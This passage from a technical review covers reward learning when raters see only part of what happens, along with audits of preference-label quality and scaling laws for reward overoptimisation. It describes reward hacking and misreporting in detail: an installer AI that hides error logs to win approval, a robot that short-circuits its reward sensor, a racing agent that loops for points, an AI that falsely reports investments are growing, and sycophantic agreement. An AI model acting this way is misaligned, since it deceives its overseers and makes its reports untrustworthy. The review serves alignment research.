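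In other cases the labels leave what the paper calls ambiguity. Two sets of values produce identical labels whenever the difference between them, averaged according to the rater's beliefs, is the same constant for every possible observation. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the AI had turned off error messages, so the labels fix only the average value of the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely, valuing both at 10 produces the same labels as valuing success with errors turned off at 20 and ordinary success at 0. A policy trained on the second set of values would turn off error messages every time. When CUDA installs half the time, moving just over half a point from ordinary success to success with errors turned off is enough to make hiding errors the best policy.

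Lang and colleagues tried the correction on four cases, giving the learning program the simulated rater's exact beliefs:

| Case | Best policy | Ordinary RLHF | Observation-aware RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% chance of success, 50% suspicion | Try it and log errors | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% chance of success, 90% suspicion | Stop after the drivers | Tries it and logs errors | Stops after the drivers |
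| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 90% trust | Default logging | Stops after Python | Default logging |
| NumPy, 50% chance of success, 10% trust | Default logging | Verbose logging | Default logging |

The correction fixed three of the four cases. It failed in the top row because of the ambiguity about successful installations. The second row has the same ambiguity, and Lang and colleagues attribute its success to luck, so only the two NumPy cases show the method working as expected from the theory. Lang and colleagues also construct an example in which values that fit the labels perfectly lead to a worse policy than ordinary RLHF would.

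Outside a simulation, nobody knows a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the labels leave no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the learned values. How small they need to be depends on the case. In the NumPy example at 10% trust, a developer who assumed 20% trust would divide 0.5 by 0.2 and value a quiet success at only 2.5, so the AI would go back to verbose logging. Assuming any trust level above 12.5% has the same effect.

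The paper suggests two ways to avoid modelling raters' beliefs. Developers could combine many cheap labels based on partial views with a few expensive ones from raters who see everything. They could also let raters question the policy about what happened, but this has the same difficulty as getting an honest answer about the diamond in the vault.

### Beliefs about features

People don't assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace histories with features, such as whether the software works or whether the AI hid an error. They assume that a rater likes or dislikes each feature by a fixed amount:

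true value = sum of (actual strength of a feature × how much the rater likes it)

rating = sum of (strength the rater believes it has × how much the rater likes it)

This also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it. Someone who reads all of a long mathematical proof may still be wrong about whether it is correct.

The developer has to infer what the rater likes from the ratings. Suppose a rater is sure that two programs work, but thinks there is a 50% chance that the AI hid an error in one and a 10% chance that it hid one in the other. They rate the programs 4.0 and 4.8. The extra 40 percentage points of suspicion lowered the rating by 0.8, so a hidden error is worth −2 and a working program is worth 5. The developer can infer this even if the rater has never seen a confirmed case of hiding and is wrong about these two programs. If the rater had been 50% suspicious of every working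 program, the developer could have learned only the combined value of 4.

Lang and Forré call a model of the rater complete when the ambiguity disappears. It is enough that weighted sums of the rater's believed feature strengths can reproduce every combination of features that can really occur. Prior knowledge can also help. If the developer knows that users value a working CUDA installation equally whether or not the AI turned off error messages, this settles how to divide the value between the two kinds of success.

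The developer still needs to know the features and the beliefs, and Lang and Forré concede that nobody has a list of the features people use. They show that a substitute model is enough if it is complete and flexible enough to represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. A richer set of features makes this flexibility easier to achieve but leaves more unknowns to determine from the ratings. They propose building the substitute from the internal representations of a large pretrained model, in the hope that human concepts correspond to simple combinations of them. They describe the proposal as preliminary and do not test it experimentally.

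Another limitation is that Lang and colleagues assume observations depend only on the state of the world, so their model doesn't cover an AI that reports on its own work. They give the example of an AI that manages someone's money and falsely says the investments are growing. In the CUDA example, a rater with 90% suspicion rewards honesty, but a note saying that the AI had decided to skip CUDA could lead the rater to reward hiding again if it brought suspicion below 83%. Lang and colleagues also assume a single rater with fixed values, whose judgement doesn't change from one comparison to the next.

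### When the reward reading itself is false

An earlier model, from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), leaves out the rater's beliefs and allows the reward signal to be wrong for any reason. Every state has a true reward and an observed one, and the two differ in corrupt states. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. In another, a real program trained on a boat-racing game circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points and lost every race. The model also covers rewards given by a deceived supervisor.

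Without some limit on the corruption, no learning method can do well in every world. For any world, there is a second one in which every true reward x becomes 1 − x and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. An agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves the same way in both. If its true reward averages 0.8 per step in one, it averages 0.2 in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that any agent's worst-case loss is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed planner is a similar construction.

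A more informative theorem assumes an easy world, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, most states are fairly good, and at most a few are corrupt. Suppose there are 100 states with readings spread evenly from 0.01 to 1, and two of them are corrupt. These could be the states with the lowest and highest readings, with their true values swapped. An agent that maximises its readings then settles in the state with a reading of 1, which is worth only 0.01, and loses 0.99 per step compared with the best state.

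An agent that treats readings as evidence about the true reward can do just as badly. It learns about each state only by visiting it, so it has no other evidence that could expose an inflated reading. Even after visiting every state, the agent prefers one reading to the others, and the state that gives this reading may be one of the two corrupt ones. The theorem describes a worst case, and a quantiliser, one of the paper's two remedies, would do much better here. Choosing at random from the 51 states with readings of at least 0.5 would earn about 0.73 per step, because only one of them is corrupt.

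Everitt and colleagues' other remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. The robot might learn in the kitchen that standing in the shower is useless. They prove that the agent can learn every true reward if each state has a report from somewhere known to be safe, or reports from more than 2q places when at most q places are corrupt. With two corrupt places, reports from five places are enough, because at least three must be right and the agent can go with the majority. Under either condition, the agent's average loss shrinks to zero over time. For the software installer, checking the computer directly would provide a report that doesn't pass through the log.

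The majority vote works because the errors depend on where the agent is when it hears the report. If people everywhere share a mistaken belief about the shower, all five reports will be wrong in the same way. Everitt and colleagues accept that their assumption suits faulty sensors better than irrational or mistaken people. Decoupled feedback therefore helps more against tampering with a log than against flattery that most raters fall for.

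### Values that never reach the labels

When raters can't see a consequence, the reward model may leave it out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a person who cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI a goal that includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs among the attributes.

They prove that if the AI settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were higher, the AI could increase its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that counts.

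Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but they measure only the first two. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. Suppose that no amount can fall below zero, and that the system starts with 1 each of revenue and quality and 7 each of diversity and well-being, for a total value of 16. Optimising revenue and quality at first raises the total, which reaches 20 when all four amounts are 5. But the measured score keeps rising until revenue and quality are both about 7.1 and the other two are zero. The total is then about 14.1, lower than at the start.

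Here the minimum of zero limits the damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal eventually pushes true utility below any given level. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. These conditions tend to hold when each further gain in an attribute is worth less than the last or is harder to achieve.

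One remedy is to make the AI hold every omitted attribute constant. Any improvement in its score is then a real improvement, but the designers would have to protect things they haven't listed. Another is to keep changing the goal so that it targets the attributes people would currently gain most from increasing, per unit of resources. In the example, revenue and quality are the right targets at the start because they are so scarce. Once all four attributes reach 5, the designers should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that such updates bring steady improvement if the AI wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

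In the model, though, the person sees the full state of the world before each update. A designer who can't observe well-being wouldn't know it had dropped to 5, and so would have no reason to stop.

A goal can also go wrong by including something it should leave out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) studies rewards that give some credit for reaching a useful intermediate stage as well as for the final goal. In its main example, reaching the goal gives a large reward once, then commits the agent to a very long stretch with little reward. Staying at the intermediate stage gives an average of a twentieth of that large reward per step. If the stretch lasts 1,000 steps, staying gives about 50 times as much reward per step, so the agent never reaches the goal. A rater who judges short clips could easily create a reward like this, since a clip of good progress deserves approval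 whether or not the agent ever reaches the goal.

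## What audits of preference data show about error and disagreement

The theorems take rates of error and disagreement as given, so researchers have to measure them in real labels. They do this by having several people judge the same pair of answers, asking new raters to repeat old comparisons, or looking for features that preferred answers share. In most of the datasets below, two people judging the same pair agree 60 to 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they chose at random.

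### How often raters agree

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers on about 320 comparisons for HH-RLHF, the company's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. Anthropic had dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest available preference, which removed the most obvious near-ties. It chose workers for their writing rather than their labelling, and didn't expect them to check many facts. The workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. The researchers suspected that the 320 comparisons were unrepresentative, because their reward model did several points worse on them than on the full test set.

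*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) later reported a lower figure. In an experiment on whether people notice when someone swaps their choice, 50 online participants compared answers from HH-RLHF and agreed with the existing labels 56.1% of the time.

Some newer datasets have higher agreement. *TaP* (2025) reports nearly 80% agreement between people on 300 samples. In *SocialArena* (2026), three raters chose among four possible verdicts and all agreed on 39% of items, compared with the 6% expected from guessing. That works out to 57% agreement between any two raters, compared with 25% from guessing.

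Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall verdict. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two people can agree about which answer is more helpful and which is safer, yet prefer different answers overall because they weigh the two qualities differently.

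### What an agreement rate leaves open

Neither InstructGPT's 73% agreement rate nor Anthropic's 63% shows how many labels are mistakes. Raters could agree 63% of the time if they all had the same preferences but each mislabeled about a quarter of the pairs. They could also agree that often without making any mistakes, if they were unanimous on 26% of pairs and evenly divided on the other 74%. More careful raters would help only in the first case.

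High agreement doesn't rule out error, because raters who are all fooled by the same trick will agree with each other. *TaP* found that language models agreed with each other on more than 90% of comparisons, more often than people did, but this may be because models with similar training share biases.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer "much better" and 59% where they had called it "slightly better". If people's choices vary independently between sittings, two people can't agree with each other more often, on average, than they agree with themselves. Inconsistency at this level would therefore explain most of the disagreement in a dataset like HH-RLHF, even if the raters all had the same values.

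But with 75 comparisons, the margin of error is about ten points either way, and the pairs were unusual because they differed in how much an assistant used the rater's personal information. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were. They often disagreed with one another about similarity of meaning, but their own scores were stable when they saw the same pair again in reverse order. This suggests that the disagreement came from lasting differences between people rather than slips.

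### How cleaning the data raises agreement

Some published datasets report much higher agreement because their makers remove disagreement first. They often measure agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked three to five people to score each pair of answers from −3 (first much better) to 3 (second much better). Agreement on the raw scores, measured by kappa, was 0.489. They kept only the three most similar scores for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those were more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Also dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

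Under this rule, if three raters score a pair 2 and the other two score it −2, the two dissenting scores are dropped and the pair looks unanimous. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used similar filtering on a larger dataset of 40,476 samples and reached a kappa of 0.890, which they also credit to strict recruitment and quality control. Better checking can improve agreement substantially. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), kappa for helpfulness ratings rose from 0.465 to 0.706 after at least two people had reviewed each one. But a kappa calculated after discarding outliers is a poor measure of how much the original raters agreed.

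### Why raters split

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined the individual labels in two datasets. They counted a pair of answers as split if raters disagreed about which was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. Raters split on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, which has four raters per pair, and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Three of the researchers then read 50 split pairs from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. A pair can have several:

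| Likely cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
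| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most splits between raters reflect individual tastes. For example, when one person asked whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift, raters split between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one, and neither choice looks like a mistake. But this conclusion is hard to reconcile with raters who reverse a third of their own choices. The researchers inferred causes from the answers and didn't ask the raters again, so they can't fully rule out that a rater who prefers the short answer today might prefer the long one next week. They also agreed only moderately with one another about the causes, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

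Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models scored pairs of responses that split the raters about as decisively as pairs the raters agreed on, even when the models were trained on every individual label instead of the majority's choice. They tested how often the gap between a model's two scores correctly identified the split pair when it was matched with an agreed pair. Bradley–Terry models trained on majority labels were right 46% of the time on MultiPref and 48% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing.

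Predicting a range of scores helped somewhat. The mean-and-variance method of Siththaranjan and colleagues reached 55% and 57%, but it was much worse at predicting which answer raters preferred. A modified version that also learned from ties and strength of preference reached 62% and 58% without losing accuracy. A developer could use such a model to flag contested pairs, though it would miss many of them.

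### Acceptable answers that lose the vote

Comparisons can make people look more divided than they are, because a rater who would accept both answers still has to choose one. Chua, Lee and colleagues (*Hidden Consensus*, 2026) asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge answers one at a time as acceptable or not. Three people judged three answers to each of 107 prompts. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to a majority, so keeping only the most popular answer would discard another that most people accepted.

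Chua and colleagues illustrate this with the date of Malaysia's independence. Someone could reasonably answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence for such differences in viewpoint than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all the answers, and if they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two majority-accepted answers. The evidence for distinct cultural viewpoints has to come from participants' written reasons instead. A reward model gives two equally popular answers similar scores, so it doesn't discard either one. One of them mostly disappears later, if strong optimisation turns a small gap in their scores into a large difference in how often the policy gives each answer.

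### What raters reward

Measuring how often raters disagree doesn't show which qualities they favor overall. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for such preferences by having GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of HH-RLHF answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic. They fitted a model to predict the raters' choices from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a large reward model trained on the same data.

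Whether an answer matched the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of raters' preferences, though not always the best. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, all else being equal. But at λ = 5, a 56–44 preference would turn an even split between two answers into 77–23.

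However, agreeing with a user is often correct. In their re-examination, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) separated users' valid claims from invalid ones. They had an AI grader rate each answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. About 92% of the time, the grader matched human judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately.

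The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they preferred the less agreeable one. Chatbot Arena contains votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains labels from people in five countries.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
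| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that raters generally prefer flattery. In HH-RLHF, the preference for agreement is much stronger for valid factual claims than for invalid moral ones. But in Chatbot Arena it is strongest for invalid moral claims, where agreement does the most harm. Shapira and colleagues conjectured that the bias would be worst where people rate answers to their own questions, as Chatbot Arena's voters do. The datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions, so the comparison is only suggestive. Even labels that favor agreement for good reasons could teach a reward model to favor agreement in general.

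Raters also reward confidence. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive an answer seemed and how highly people rated it. Better answers may simply sound more assertive, so the researchers also gave models hidden instructions to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors they noticed, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

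The crowdworkers missed more factual errors in assertive answers. They reported more errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious answers. Factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. A policy could therefore gain approval by sounding more confident without becoming more accurate.

The preference for longer answers looks weaker in HH-RLHF. Wu trained a reward model on the original labels and found a correlation of 0.16 between an answer's length and its score, so length accounts for less than 3% of the variation in scores. Zhang and colleagues' table suggests that the average effect can be small partly because people often disagree about how long an answer should be.

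### The UltraFeedback scoring bug

Labels can also go wrong after the rater has finished. In UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset released in October 2023, GPT-4 rather than people scored the answers. That November, dvsrepo (2023) reported in *Curate UltraFeedack dataset's overall_score*, on the software site GitHub, that answers given scores of 1 or less had ended up with high scores such as 10, and that one such answer was enough to make a terrible response the preferred one.

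According to Wu, the correction changed the preferred answer in nearly half of all examples. Developers had already used the faulty scores to train chatbots, including Zephyr. dvilasuero, who helped build a corrected version, describes finding the problem without statistics, by sorting the data by highest score and noticing that many of the top answers were bad. GPT-4's written critiques of those answers were negative, which confirmed that their high scores were wrong. Running the same faulty software twice and comparing the scores would not have revealed the error.

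*Helpful or Safe?* points out that GPT-4 scored each answer on four qualities, including helpfulness and honesty, but a popular version of the dataset reduces these scores to a label marking one answer as preferred and another as rejected. Even if the scores are correct, that single label has to favour either helpfulness or safety when the two conflict.

### Labels with no settled preference behind them

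Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that some labels record no preference at all. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and can give an essentially random answer when asked again months later. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such answers from preferences people construct on the spot, which depend on what they happen to notice but still carry some information about their values.

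In PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' answers, one person scored the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is from 0 to 100, one rater gave 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone scored identical content at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% as having no preference behind them and 32% as reflecting a preference constructed on the spot. These percentages describe only the inconsistent cases, not labels in general. The classification depends partly on content, since the researchers assume nobody could have a real preference about a greeting.

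Inconsistent raters in PluriHarms gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average than consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that the errors lean towards permissiveness and don't average out. But the lower ratings could also arise because someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

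Critics could reply that a better noise model, with separate settings for each rater, would handle all this. If someone picks answer A in 75% of contexts, learning a weak preference for A seems reasonable. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this for constructed preferences but say that a label that reflects no preference should count for little or nothing. They leave open whether removing such labels improves reward models. They also concede that many labels probably reflect stable preferences, particularly when the answers clearly differ in quality.

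Asking each rater the same question more than once may not reveal that raters interpret it differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both can answer consistently while judging different qualities.

### The untested hypothesis about stress

A rater's state of mind could also shift labels in one direction. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress might prefer different answers, perhaps ones that offer quick, strong emotional validation.

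Suppose calm raters choose a warmly validating answer half the time and stressed raters choose it 70% of the time. If half the labels come from each group, the answer wins 60% of comparisons, and collecting more labels under the same conditions only makes the 60% estimate more precise. Checking whether raters agree wouldn't expose the shift either, since raters who work under the same conditions could lean the same way.

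Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer predictions and a plan for an audit, but no measurements of raters, and nobody has tested the predictions. Most public evidence of stress in this kind of work comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from ranking chatbots' answers. Public datasets rarely record workload, breaks or what a rater had read beforehand, so testing some of the predictions would require companies' private data.

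### From the labels to the trained policy

Auditors can find faults in preference data before training begins, as with UltraFeedback, and measure what the labels reward, but they can't tell from the labels alone how the policy will behave. Sharma and colleagues tested this with Claude 2's reward model, which had been trained partly on the data they audited. Among other things, they measured how often a model went along with a user who credited a famous poem to the wrong poet. This became more common during reinforcement learning but less common under best-of-n sampling, although both used the same reward model. The policy was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning started, so the reward model can't be the only cause.

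Audits of preference labels cannot reveal some causes of inappropriate agreement, because those causes arise only after training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models.

An audit also covers only the kinds of answers that raters saw. Anthropic's researchers wrote a detailed but subtly wrong explanation of US presidential elections, and their reward model scored it much higher than an honest admission of ignorance. The model had trained only on answers written by language models, so the researchers thought the human-written explanation might have been too unlike the answers that raters had labelled.

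## Experiments with simulated raters and deliberately corrupted labels

Checking whether a policy has really improved requires new judgements of its outputs at every stage of training, and collecting that many from people is expensive. Researchers therefore often replace the human raters with a large reward model, called the gold model, and treat its scores as the truth. The gold model labels pairs of answers, a smaller proxy model learns from those labels, and training or best-of-n sampling then optimises the proxy's score. Because the gold model can score any answer cheaply, researchers can see exactly where the two scores diverge.

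### The overoptimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Their gold model was the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The proxies had 3 million to 3 billion parameters and learned from 90,000 of these labels. The policy usually had 1.2 billion parameters.

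As optimisation continued, the gold reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting one. Two constants, g for gain and h for harm, then describe each curve:

best-of-n: gold reward = d × (g − h × d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d × (g − h × log d)

(These constants are α and β in the paper, where β is unrelated to choice sharpness.) The best-of-n curve peaks at d = g/(2h) and returns to zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak. A policy optimized that far is no better than the initial policy, although its proxy reward is still rising.

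Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well.

As the proxy's number of parameters grew, h shrank smoothly. Under reinforcement learning g hardly changed, so a larger proxy mainly delayed and softened the decline. More labels also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Quadrupling the number of labels made a clear difference, but training on the same labels four times instead of once made none.

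Random error alone can't explain the fall in true reward. If the proxy reward were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward would bring half a point of true reward on average. More noise would make that fraction smaller but never negative. Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mostly from answers unlike the labelled ones. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

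Their most awkward result for ordinary practice is that, at any given KL divergence, policies trained with a KL penalty had the same gold reward as policies trained without one. The penalty only made training settle sooner, as stopping early would have done. They warn that this result could depend heavily on the training settings. Policy size also mattered less than they expected. A 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than a smaller one and gained less, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. They tried only these two sizes.

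The formula also predicts a benefit from collecting labels throughout training. Suppose a developer splits the same total distance d into k equal rounds and retrains the reward model on fresh labels before each one. If g and h stay the same, the final gold reward is higher than in a single run by h × d × log k. At the distance where a single run peaks, four rounds would give about 2.4 times the gold reward. Gao and colleagues did not test this, but it fits Christiano and colleagues' experience that labels gathered throughout training kept the policy from exploiting the reward model.

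The same rise and fall occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters directly on comparisons of summaries, using direct preference optimization and two similar methods. They used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold standard. With loose KL limits, the policies often performed best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the results well, but a parabola in d fitted about equally well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact shape of the curve. The largest model showed little or no overoptimisation when the training method aimed for a fixed margin between the two answers instead of an ever larger one.

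Accuracy on comparisons was a poor predictor of how good the trained policy would be. Among models of the same size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between how often a model ranked pairs correctly and how good its own summaries were. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports a similar result on writing tasks for reward models that write out their judgements. Models that reasoned before judging did better on fixed test sets than those that didn't, but usually did worse once a policy was trained against them. Some partly trained reward models also produced better policies than fully trained ones.

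### How far a given amount of data lets a policy go

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* uses a simple selection problem to derive what KL limit the available labels can support. In this problem, the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s.

The best of N random draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average when N is large. Best-of-N sampling has a KL divergence of roughly log N, so a policy with a KL budget of K can gain at most about s√(2K). The labels impose a separate limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and in this model they carry no information about any others. If a share p of those answers is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM. The smaller limit is the one that matters:

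gain ≤ s × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

A developer can come within a constant factor of the bound by using the M comparisons on every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives their full order, and then choosing the best relevant one.

The paper's rule is that the KL budget should grow in line with log(pM). With less, the policy misses improvements that the labels could support, and with more it risks overoptimisation. If p were 1%, the formulas would give:

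| Comparisons (M) | KL budget, log(pM) | Limit on gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3.4 nats | 2.6 |
| 30,000 | 5.7 nats | 3.4 |
| 300,000 | 8.0 nats | 4.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 10.3 nats | 4.5 |

Ten times as many labels therefore allow another 2.3 nats, and each such increase adds less reward than the last. The 1% is invented, though. The paper treats p as a stylised measure of how well labels on one prompt carry over to others and doesn't estimate it, so the table shows how the budget should grow with more labels but not how large it should be to begin with.

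To test the growth rate, the researchers used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. The peak gain followed √(log M) closely, with an R² between 0.97 and 0.99 on clean labels and about 0.95 to 0.96 on noisy ones. (An R² of 1 is a perfect fit.)

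Plain log M fitted nearly as well, at 0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when that proxy's labels were noisy. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. The researchers also found each peak from the gold reward, which a developer can't see. They tested an idealised form of KL-penalised training by reweighting existing answers, without training a policy, and got similar results.

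In theory, an ideal reward model would give each answer its expected true reward given the labels, so an answer the labels give no information about would get an average score. Optimising harder against such a model would make the gain in true reward level off but never fall. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues the gain does fall, so the proxy reward models must be giving high scores to answers without good evidence.

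### What a gold model leaves out

In these experiments, the gold model's scores are correct by definition. If the gold model scores flattery too highly, perhaps because it was trained on labels from people who did the same, flattering answers count as good. A proxy that copies this bias perfectly then shows no overoptimisation, however much the policy flatters. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their study is that it measures the mismatch between the reward model and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want.

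A gold model's labels also don't reproduce the effects of rater fatigue or of differences in standards between raters. Gao and colleagues add that their policies were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and that their curves may not hold for policies that can.

The method may underestimate even the reward model's own mistakes. The gold model and the proxies in the OpenAI study were all versions of GPT-3, so they may have made some of the same errors, which comparing them can't reveal. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* partly avoids this problem by pairing a Llama gold model with Qwen proxies, which come from a different developer.

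### Reversing labels on purpose

A gold model that always labels the response it scores higher as preferred produces no labelling errors, so researchers who want to study errors have to add them. Wu found that human participants rarely noticed when someone swapped their choices. Wu also reversed a random share of the labels in HH-RLHF and trained reward models of 86 million and 2 billion parameters on the altered data.

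The average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected answers halved when 16.3% of labels were wrong for the smaller model, and 32.6% for the larger one. The random-flip calculation puts the halving point at 25% or below for any pair, so the larger model held up better than it should have, perhaps because one pass over the data had not fitted the labels exactly. Accuracy on held-out comparisons changed much less. For the smaller model:

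| Labels reversed | Fall in accuracy | Pairs ranked differently from the uncorrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30% | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50% | 17.4 points | 44% |

A developer would probably overlook a fall of 0.9 points, even though the model now ranked one pair in nine differently. Wu could reliably detect 20% corruption by comparing a single model with one trained on uncorrupted labels, but a developer who had labels known to be clean would train on those instead.

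At 50% the labels carry no information, and accuracy is close to chance. The scores still had a rank correlation of 0.39 with answer length, so a policy trained on them might learn to write longer answers.

Wu then chose which 30% of labels to reverse. Reversing the clearest cases left most of the signal intact, but reversing the closest calls nearly destroyed it and changed the ranking of 40% of pairs, almost as many as random labels did. This is surprising, because reversing a near-tie should lose little information. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn mostly from close calls, but the experiment doesn't test this directly.

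Wu reversed the label on every close call. People do make most of their mistakes on close calls, but a rater who can't tell two answers apart and guesses will be right about half the time. The noisy labels in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* are closer to guessing. A third of them were wrong, mostly on close calls, but Bradley–Terry noise never reverses more than half the labels on any kind of pair, and rewards kept growing with more data. Errors on close calls therefore seem to do severe damage when raters are consistently wrong, but much less when they are unsure.

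To test how corrupted labels affect a policy's answers, Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to choose among them. With half the labels reversed, the chosen answers were no better than random picks. The reward model's scores for the chosen answers still rose steadily with n, the number of answers it chose from. This would happen with any scorer, because the highest of 64 random numbers tends to be higher than the highest of 8.

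The gold standard in this test was the reward model trained on the uncorrupted HH-RLHF labels, so the test measures how far corruption moves a policy away from those labels. It can't measure the quality of the labels themselves, on which Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time.

### Wrong answer keys in reasoning training

Developers sometimes check a model's answers automatically against recorded answers instead of using a reward model, as in mathematics, but the recorded answers can be wrong too. Several papers from 2026 reach opposite conclusions about how much these errors matter.

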